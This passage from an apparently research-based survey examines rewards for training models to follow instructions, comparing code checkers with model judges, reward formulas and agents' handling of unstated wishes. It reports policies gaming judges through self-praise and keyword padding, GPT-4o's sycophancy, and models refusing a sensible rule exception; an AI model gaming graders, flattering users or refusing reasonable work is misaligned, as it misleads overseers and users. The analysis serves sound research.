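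Warning the judge didn't help. Liu and colleagues told their judges from the start to treat any response crafted to get a high score as very poor. They rewrote the instructions several times to target what the policy was doing, but the reference judge still missed it. In *OPD Before RL*, adding one instruction halved the inflated score. The difference may be that the science policy had never trained against a judge with that instruction, whereas any trick that Liu and colleagues' policies learned had already got past the warning.

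### Why agreement on a test set is not enough

Before using the judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Did its policies keep a high reference score? |
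|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 85.9 | Yes, by misleading it |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 89.3 | Yes, by misleading it |

Agreement didn't predict training results. The reference judge gave low scores to policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, and high scores to policies trained with a judge whose agreement was almost four points lower.

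Training the smaller judge to imitate the reference judge's reasoning did make a difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that this finer-grained supervision may be essential for a good training judge. Given what the policies learned, it may also have passed the reference judge's blind spots on to the smaller judge, so that whatever earned high scores from one earned them from the other.

A fixed test set is a poor measure of this risk because its responses come from models that weren't trained on that judge's scores. Suppose the judge scores one unusual kind of response too highly, and that kind makes up one in a thousand test responses. The mistake hardly affects the judge's agreement on the test set. But if the policy ever produces such a response, training will make that kind more common, until it may be most of what the policy writes.

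*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks this in medicine and science using a panel of three leading models from different companies. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science.

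The judge gpt-oss-120b had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. With this judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. So accuracy on a test set still matters, though it doesn't guarantee safety under training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a different defence. It leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step so that the policy has no fixed target, and it reports that leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria works best.

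Many of the wrong credits in the panel study did not involve self-praise. In about a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the response met only one. If a rubric for the sky prompt asked for an explanation that was both correct and suitable for a six-year-old, a judge that makes this mistake could pass an answer that correctly cites the inverse fourth power of wavelength but that a six-year-old wouldn't understand.

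A less accurate judge can also produce a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties within a group, which gives GRPO more to learn from.

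A judge's measured agreement with people may be too optimistic if developers tuned the judge to increase it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. The same paper describes an automated optimizer that rewrote another model's prompt to raise its score. The new prompt made the model open every explanation with a fixed passage full of keywords that a judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the passage added no meaning.

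If developers had used that judge for both training and evaluation, the higher pass rate would have looked like progress. Using a different judge for evaluation is safer, but the policies that misled gpt-oss-120b also misled GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company. Liu and colleagues found the problem only by reading the responses.

### When the user is the judge

People can also reward a response for how it makes them feel. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the closest counterpart to self-praise when the judge is human. If the parent had written "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea, right? Explain in three sentences", a friendly three-sentence response that agreed would meet the constraint and might well earn a thumbs-up, but it would teach the child something false.

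In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

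In OpenAI's tests before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

The reward included users' approval, and the trial then measured users' approval again, which resembles using one judge for both training and evaluation. People who like agreeable responses when they rate them will probably also like them in a trial, so the trial couldn't show that their approval had become a poor guide to what was good for them.

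The episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that in earlier research some kinds of sycophancy become stronger after training on human preferences, but that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the possible causes.

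Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, a user who clicks thumbs-up rates a response to their own question, often about their own ideas or behaviour. The user knows far more than a labeler about what they wanted, but also has more reason to enjoy being told they are right.

### Are judges easier to exploit than checkers?

Guo and colleagues found that adding model-judged criteria to their scripts slightly lowered the hack rate on trap prompts, and they suggest that such criteria may be harder to exploit than scripts.

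The comparison favours the judge, however. Responses in the mixed run had to pass the scripts as well as the criteria, so the result shows the effect of adding a judge to the scripts, not of replacing them with one. The trap prompts also test for shortcuts that get past scripts, not for self-praise, so a policy that misled the judge could still have been scored as honest.

Checkers and judges are probably better compared by how their failures develop. A developer can find a gap in a checker by reading its code, but the checker's consistency makes the gap easy for a policy to learn to exploit. Nobody can read through a judge in the same way to find the phrases that sway it, and a policy may take longer to discover what works because the judge's verdict may vary from one call to the next.

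Once a policy has learned to exploit a judge, though, the result can be harder to notice. A person who gets "config" instead of an explanation knows at once that something has gone wrong, but training against a judge selects for responses that look good to a reader, whether that reader is a user or the judge in a benchmark. The problem can also be harder to fix. A developer can often close a gap in a checker with a few lines of code, whereas a new criterion or warning for a judge has to be applied by the same judge, and further training may still turn up responses that exploit what the judge misses.

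Each signal can expose some of the damage done by training on the other. Judges gave "config" the lowest possible rating, and the code checks in IFBench detected harm from self-praise that did not show up on Arena-Hard. But this works only where both signals can measure the result. For example, if a response assures the judge that a six-year-old would understand it, no checker can test that claim.

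## Combining checkers with judges and other quality signals

Evaluating a model with a different signal from the one used in training reveals the damage only after training has caused it. Several research groups have instead added a second signal to the reward, so that passing the checks is no longer enough. Their formulas differ mainly in how they score a good answer that breaks a constraint and an empty answer that meets every constraint.

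The four responses to the sky prompt make the formulas easy to compare. Responses A and B are both good explanations, A in three sentences and B in four. C is "Scatter. Scatter. Scatter." and D is off-topic. With partial credit, the checkers alone give them 1, 0.5, 1 and 0. A combined reward should at least rank A above C, and most parents would also want it to rank B above C.

### Four formulas

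One approach is to give each constraint to whichever signal can measure it. *VerIF* treats constraints on length, format and keywords as hard, and all others, such as style, as soft. Code checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons before answering, judges the soft ones. The reward is

reward = (code + judge) / 2

where "code" is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and "judge" is 1 if QwQ-32B decides that it meets every soft one. Otherwise each is 0.

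Neither term covers the request itself. Both constraints in the sky prompt are hard, so C still gets the same reward as A. Suppose the parent had also asked for a comparison a child would know, and A and B each contained one. The rewards would then be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because an empty answer can't meet the soft constraint.

Guo and colleagues add the request explicitly, through IntentCheck, their judge of whether a response fulfils the instruction's purpose. The response must pass this test and every other one:

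reward = intent × script₁ × … × scriptₘ × criterion₁ × … × criterionₖ

Each factor is 0 or 1. The scripts are code checks, and the criteria are questions for the judge about qualities such as style. This conjunction rewards only A. The empty answer no longer earns a reward, but B also scores 0, the same as the off-topic reply.

Pyatkin and colleagues instead adjust the checker reward, V, according to a score, S, from the general reward model built for Tülu 3:

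```
reward = V + 1      if V > 0 and S > 7
         V − 0.5    if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
         V          if V ≤ 0
```

The cutoff of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. If A and B score above it and C scores below it, the four rewards are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the good answer that broke a constraint now gets a higher reward than the empty one.

The gap of 1.5 between a well-rated and a poorly rated response is larger than the checker reward's whole range, if that range is 0 to 1. A well-rated response that meets one constraint out of five earns 1.2, more than the 0.5 a poorly rated response earns by meeting all five. A poorly rated response that meets one out of five earns −0.3, less than it would earn by meeting none.

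CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), the method from Yoon and colleagues, needs no judge. It uses the likelihood of the response given the request alone, the term that their Bayes argument found missing from checker rewards. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the frozen starting model gives to a response when it sees only the request. Before training, the starting model writes two reference responses, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. Scoring these in the same way gives a lower bound, ℓ₀, and an upper bound, ℓ₁. The reward is then

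```
reward = V        if ℓ < ℓ₀
         V + α    if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and V > 0
         0        if ℓ > ℓ₁
```

with α set to 0.1. A response earns the bonus if it is at least as likely an answer to the request as the one the model wrote before training. The upper bound is there because very predictable text, such as a repeated phrase, also has a high likelihood. If the two bounds come out in the wrong order, no response gets a bonus, and any response above ℓ₁ still gets 0.

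If A and B fall between the bounds and C falls below them, the rewards are 1.1, 0.6, 1 and 0. The table gives each reward for the original sky prompt, with the GRPO advantage in parentheses. Its figures for the divided reward count only the code's verdict.

| Response | Checkers alone | Divided (VerIF) | Conjunction | Preference-model rule | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, three sentences | 1 (0.90) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.73) | 2 (1.26) | 1.1 (0.98) |
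| B: good, four sentences | 0.5 (−0.30) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1.5 (0.63) | 0.6 (−0.17) |
| C: "Scatter. Scatter. Scatter." | 1 (0.90) | 1 (1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.5 (−0.63) | 1 (0.75) |
| D: off-topic | 0 (−1.51) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.26) | 0 (−1.56) |

Under CALIF, the empty answer still scores well above the group's average, so this update would reinforce it. Even a small bonus can matter, though, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose the policy improves until all four responses pass both checks, and three are good explanations while the fourth is the empty answer. The rewards are then 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, and the empty answer's advantage is −1.73. A bonus of 0.001 would produce the same advantages, which may explain why Yoon and colleagues found that every bonus they tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved response quality.

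### What the answers gain and the constraints lose

The preference-model rule and CALIF can each be compared against training with checkers alone, using the same starting models. The CALIF figures are averages over five settings on IFBench.

| | Starting model | Checkers alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-model rule: IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| Preference-model rule: IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
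| Preference-model rule: AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| CALIF: constraint satisfaction (0–100) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| CALIF: response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

On IFBench, the model trained with Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward kept less than a quarter of the improvement from training with checkers alone, though they describe its instruction-following scores as slightly lower. It also avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval that came with checkers alone. The mixed run sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16, and its scores come from step 1,100, so the setup may explain part of the smaller improvement on IFBench.

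CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction, and response quality ended slightly above where it started. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared 1,500 pairs of responses, preferring CALIF's in 1,065 and the checker-trained model's in 222, with the rest counted as ties. Given the prompt that had produced "config", the model trained with CALIF explained the code in three sentences without repeating any word too often.

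On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checkers alone did so in 14. CALIF did worse than checkers alone in four comparisons, all on format, the category closest to what the checkers had rewarded.

#### Both bounds matter

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the formula to see what each did, using Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
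|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, even very unlikely answers receive the bonus, and the model ends up much like one trained with checkers alone. Without the upper bound, responses grow longer and quality falls. The version that simply rewards likelihood has the lowest quality.

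The upper bound is rough because it comes from a single sampled response. If the policy wrote exactly as the starting model does when it sees only the request, about half of its responses would exceed the bound by chance and earn no reward. This seems to matter little in practice, since the results hardly changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight responses each, once with a narrower region and once with a wider one. The method assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, so it would be a poor choice for a model that doesn't.

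Constraint satisfaction was 23.00 with the KL penalty that fully protected quality, compared with 28.78 for CALIF. The KL penalty discourages any departure from the starting model's responses to the full prompt, including changes that fix a broken constraint. CALIF allows the policy to change as long as the response remains a plausible answer to the request, and it worked even without a KL penalty.

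#### Likelihood or a judge?

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a judge could award the same bonus by adding 0.1 whenever a response met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. They tried two judges, the starting model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

With Tülu-3-8B-DPO as the policy, the larger judge led to higher response quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). The pattern was the same with Qwen3-4B reasoning before it answered, with quality at 5.32 against 4.95 and constraint satisfaction at 41.00 against 43.33. CALIF had the best score on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen.

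The training judges used the same scoring prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to measure quality, which probably helped them on that measure. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that training with a judge produces better answers than training with CALIF. CALIF also needs less compute, since it adds at most one extra pass through a model the training run already has in memory. But likelihood can't establish that an explanation is true, so a fluent answer that falsely says the sky reflects the sea could also earn the bonus.

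#### Requiring everything at once

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck lowered the hack rate on their trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The run with scripts alone peaked much higher, at 65.7%, so the figures don't all come from a single comparison. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking nearly as much as a 32-billion-parameter one.

The complete method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7, while its average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed, from 67.0 to 67.2. Of the four models trained this way, a 32-billion-parameter model had the highest IFEval score, at 87.4. The run without IntentCheck scored higher, at 90.0, but it was reward hacking.

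An all-or-nothing reward also depends on prompts of the right difficulty. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write eight responses to each candidate prompt and kept the prompt if one to four of them passed. They added constraints to prompts that were too easy. After five rounds, 7,324 prompts qualified, and 10,772 still had no passing response. They then removed tasks such as mathematics and code, which left 3,625 prompts for training.

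The lower limit matters because their training run sampled only five responses per prompt. If the policy passes one time in eight, about half of its groups contain no pass, and it learns nothing from them. When Guo and colleagues skipped the filter for overly hard prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score dropped from 83.7 to 79.1.

### Do judged constraints help or add noise?

VerIF's prompts come from existing pairs of instructions and responses. Llama 3.1 70B described constraints that each response already met, such as a particular style, and a script derived length limits from the response's length. This avoids most contradictory prompts, because at least one known response meets all the constraints. The dataset, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft.

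*VerIF* tests what code checkers and judges each contribute by removing one part of the reward at a time. It starts from the version of Tülu 3 trained only on demonstrations. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages, and CFBench uses a judge to score many types of constraint.

| What the reward covers | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
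| Hard constraints by code, soft ones by QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| All constraints by QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Only soft constraints, by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Only hard constraints, by code | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Hard constraints by code, soft ones by Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The run without code reached 76.2 on IFEval, but nothing scored the hard constraints in that run, so the result exaggerates the importance of the code. When QwQ-32B judged those constraints instead, the score was 81.7, only 2.8 points below the full method. Removing the judge hurt performance more. The code-only model scored lower than the full method on all three benchmarks, and on CFBench it finished four points below the starting model.

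The full method also raised the AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, although no part of the reward checks whether the response answers the request. Soft constraints drawn from real answers probably require some substance, like the child's comparison in the sky example. The starting model also had less response quality to lose than the preference-trained Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues used.

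The judge made training much slower because it took about 180 seconds to score each batch on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of each training step's time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's evaluations took 120 seconds on one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

#### The case for precise rewards

In *Precision over Diversity* (January 2026), Zeng, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same dataset. They argue that an accurate reward matters more than a wide range of constraints, because a policy can exploit a judge that misses violations. They trained four models on hard constraints, on soft constraints and on both, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

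| Starting model | Before | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard constraints alone beat soft constraints alone for every model. Hard constraints and the mixture each won for two of the four models, by at most 0.6 points, so the table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that hard constraints consistently beat the mixture. On CFBench, the mixture did at least as well as hard constraints for all four models. Matching the mixture is still a strong result, because hard constraints made up less than a quarter of the data and needed no judge.

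Zeng and colleagues also checked each signal against the verdicts of three experts on 200 prompts. Qwen3-32B, the judge in their training runs, caught only 20.9% of the responses that broke a soft constraint when it considered all the constraints together, and 54.7% when it considered them one at a time. The code checkers caught 81.2% of the responses that broke a hard constraint.

To isolate the effect of such errors, they trained on hard constraints and randomly replaced some rewards with a pass. Replacing up to 10% of rewards did no harm, but replacing more lowered the scores. A judge that misses most violations makes far more errors than that, and its errors aren't random.

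#### Why the two papers disagree

The results conflict most clearly on CFBench. Training with code alone lowered the score from 63 to 59 in *VerIF* but raised it from 44 to 49 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Zeng and colleagues built a separate set of prompts containing only hard constraints, whereas the code-only run in *VerIF* seems to have kept the full prompts and stopped scoring the soft constraints. If so, the model saw requests for a certain style or content but was not penalized for ignoring them. The drop on CFBench may then come from teaching the model to ignore soft constraints. Training on prompts with only hard constraints would not necessarily do this.

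The judges also differed. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, QwQ-32B, which *VerIF* used, caught 33.1% of soft violations, while their own judge caught 20.9%. QwQ-32B's rate is still low, but the choice of judge clearly affects training. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason before answering, lowered VerIF's IFEval score by 7.6 points. This fits the argument for precision better than a general argument against judges.

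VerIF averages its two verdicts, so a response can earn half the reward by passing either the code check or the judge's check. Zeng and colleagues give a reward only if the response meets every constraint. They also began with models already trained extensively to follow instructions, whereas *VerIF* began with models that hadn't been trained on preferences and may have had more to gain from feedback on content.

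Three of the five benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues average use only code checks, which favours training on hard constraints. A bigger problem is that they compare scores from two different starting models when they report that IF-RLVR lowers a model's score on grade-school mathematics by 76.8 points, to 15.3. Pyatkin and colleagues got the 15.3 by training a base model with no earlier instruction training, but the drop is measured from the score of an instruction-tuned model. The Tülu model that they trained with IF-RLVR lost only 1.1 points on the same test.

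#### At most one soft constraint

Zeng and colleagues recommend a recipe that keeps the judge. It first trains briefly on the mixed data and discards every prompt on which no response earned a reward. It then limits each remaining prompt to one soft constraint, because judges make more mistakes on prompts with several.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the filter raised the average from 57.26 with the unfiltered mixture to 62.73, and the limit on soft constraints raised it to 64.79. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the recipe also cut the time per training step by 58%, from 19.63 minutes with the mixture to 8.23.

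Most of the improvement therefore came from the filter, but precision probably wasn't the reason. A prompt on which every response earns 0 produces no advantages under GRPO, so it wastes part of the batch but doesn't mislead the policy. The filter would also keep an impossible prompt if a lenient judge sometimes passed responses to it. The gain more likely came from training on prompts the policy could learn from, which is also what Guo and colleagues found with their difficulty filter. The smaller gain from limiting soft constraints is better evidence for precision, although that step also makes the prompts easier.

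Zeng and colleagues also argue from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. After training on hard constraints, the model attended more to the request and less to the constraints, while training on soft constraints had the opposite effect. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a general skill of following instructions, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of that skill. A model can also attend to a request without answering it, and in other experiments, models trained with checkers became worse at answering requests.

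### A judge that can run code

Dividing constraints between code and a judge requires someone to sort them in advance. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, leave the sorting to the judge. Their system, ReVeR, writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge can then write and run a short Python program to check anything countable, and it assesses the rest by reading the response.

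One example asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR's program counted the p's and chose the first response in all six runs. A judge that only read the responses chose the second every time, even though its rubric included the same rule.

ReVeR's rubric separates hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. With P principles, the total is

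score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × P)

The second term is always less than 1, so higher quality can never make up for a broken hard rule. For the sky prompt, the winner depends on whether the rubric treats "explains why the sky is blue" as a hard rule or only a principle. If it is a hard rule, alongside the three sentences and the word "scatter", then B and C each meet two hard rules, and B wins on clarity. If it is only a principle, C meets two and B meets one, so the empty answer wins however good B is.

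The rubric writer is not reliable enough to rule out the second case. On instruction-following prompts, ReVeR's rubrics included 47.2% of the criteria that experts had written. After Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer to help the judge pick the preferred response in a pair, that share fell to 39.2%. The new rubrics often omitted explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities, such as accuracy. Even so, the judge's accuracy on these prompts rose slightly, from 61.0% to 62.1%.

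Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several of these rewards. The original version of ReVeR raised the model's strict IFEval score from 72.1 to 76.0. Rubric-ARM, a larger judge that compares responses by reading them, lowered the IFEval score to 63.4 but raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.9 to 62.0. Of the 541 IFEval responses from the Rubric-ARM policy, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with at most two from either policy trained with ReVeR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because the two systems also use different rubrics and Rubric-ARM judges responses in pairs.

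### Released models

Developers have used several of these components, though not always in the reward. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the most common method in technical reports is to generate training data for instruction following. Nvidia, for example, combined synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraints for Nemotron-4 340B. Guo and colleagues write that the Allen Institute for AI limited over-optimization in Tülu 3 by stopping training when general performance began to decline. They object that early stopping trades instruction following against general ability and does not fix the flaw in the reward.

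Yoon and colleagues measured lower response quality after OLMo 3's last stage of training, which combined code-checked instruction following with other tasks. Mixing tasks in a training run is different from combining signals in the reward for a single response. A mathematics problem elsewhere in the batch can help preserve the model's mathematical ability, but it doesn't make an empty answer to the sky prompt score lower than a good one.

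## What users leave unsaid, and when a rule should bend

A physics student who typed the parent's prompt word for word would be glad to read about the inverse fourth power, but the parent wouldn't. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the response gives the same explanation the same score for both, so it can't train the policy to give each of them what they want.

The reward often doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the policy writes three explanations of three sentences each, two for physicists and one for a child, and a fourth response that only asks "Who is this for?" If all three explanations use the word "scatter", the checkers give each of them 1 and the question 0. A rubric drawn from the prompt would give the same scores, because the question meets none of its criteria. Under GRPO, each explanation then has an advantage of 0.58 and the question has an advantage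 of −1.73. Training reinforces the three explanations equally and discourages the question, although the parent's answer would have shown which explanation to give. A developer could add a criterion such as "uses simple words", but then the student would get the explanation for a child.

When a user leaves part of a request unstated, the model should look up the missing detail if it can, for example in the user's calendar, and act on it. If only the user knows the detail, the model has to ask or guess. Sometimes a prompt states a rule clearly, but a case comes up that the rule's author didn't foresee and would want to treat as an exception.

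### Details the model can find

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models look for such details. The models worked as agents, acting through tools on a simulated iPhone. In one example, the user asks the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb. If the user is at a medical appointment, they may want emergency contacts to get through, so an agent that silences everything has followed the wording of the request but missed its purpose.

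The benchmark has 205 scenarios in four categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb | Let emergency contacts through during the appointment |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files that have no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's email thread to a new vendor | Take out internal comments about pricing first |
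| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling with a grandmother | The user has impaired vision and needs larger text and voice guidance |

Each scenario is a single text file that lists the phone's apps and settings, the actions the agent can take, some rules that the agent can't see, and a rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following the file. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, so each of them would hear only one channel, and the sound is balanced far to the right. To pass, the agent has to connect the AirPods, switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the phone switches to mono. The user doesn't mention these problems, but the agent can find them all by checking the settings.

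Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had one model draft each scenario and make it harder until a second model failed it. A person then refined the draft, and two experts checked that an agent could discover the requirements and that most users would share them. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if at least one leading model passed it completely and at least one scored 70% or less.

GPT-5.2 judges whether an agent meets each criterion in a scenario's rubric, based on the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the phone. The agent passes if it meets every criterion. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, and the median model passed about 25%. Failures were often partial, since GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed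 20.5% and 33.7%.

These rates show that the models had trouble with unstated wishes they could have discovered. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures, they often found that the agent had acted immediately, without checking for things like a calendar conflict. The rates don't measure how often agents miss unstated wishes in ordinary use, because the selection removed every scenario that all the leading models passed.

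The AirPods rubric also shows that code can score some unstated wishes. The phone's mono setting is either on or off, and a checker could read it as easily as it counts sentences. Unlike with an ordinary prompt, the rubric's writer also controlled the situation behind the request, and so knew more than the user had typed. A developer could train a policy on scenarios like these, but the reward would then reflect what the scenario writers think users expect. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that these expectations may not hold across cultures, age groups and levels of technical experience.

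### Details only the user knows

The agents in *Implicit Intelligence* couldn't ask the user questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could. They took long tasks that leading models could complete at least in part and deleted one or two details from each prompt. A deleted detail might concern the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which dataset to use) or the context (such as which team should receive a report).

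They then ran agents several times on each shortened prompt to see whether the missing detail mattered. If every attempt failed, they called the detail outcome-critical, and if every attempt reached the same successful result, they called it benign. Prompts with some successes and varying results went into a middle group. They discarded prompts that had turned into different but complete tasks. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which is still a clear request.

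The final 285 prompts come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. In one set of runs, the agents could send questions to a simulated user, a language model with access to the missing details.

Letting models ask the user for missing details helped a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original MCP-Atlas task at least once in three attempts. With details missing, it did so on 47% of the prompts when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. Models differed widely in how often they asked. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked the user at least one question.

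| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked most often and gained the most, with its score rising from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, but it had the highest score without asking, 79%. Pu and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes find a missing detail by exploring its surroundings, and there is a lot to explore in a code repository.

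GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions. Among attempts that included a question, a judge marked 38% of GPT-5.2's as over-clarifying, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but marked 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's as asking too little. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption when a detail in the prompt was replaced with something vague, such as "the file". Deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to notice.

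Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer is greater than the cost of the interruption. In the simplest case, where the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask if

p · L > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question to the user. If the model guesses wrong about the sky, the parent loses half a minute and types a second prompt, so guessing is reasonable even when p is high. If the model is about to delete the only copy of a document, L is large enough to justify a question even when p is low.

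Models can respond to c when the prompt mentions it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Asking improved partial progress on the tasks by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

A reward for a single response can't include this calculation, because the response is scored before the user can answer. To reward a useful question, training would have to continue the conversation, score the final result and subtract something for each interruption. Pu and colleagues built most of what this would need and name training on underspecified tasks as future work. However, their simulated user is easier to deal with than a real one, because it has the missing detail ready and never gets annoyed.

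### Rules whose author would want an exception

A friend needs flour for a birthday cake and asks you not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01. Do you buy it?

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put this question to 303 people in the United States and to 13 language models. Of the people who saw this price, 92.3% said they would buy the flour. Most of the models nearly always refused.

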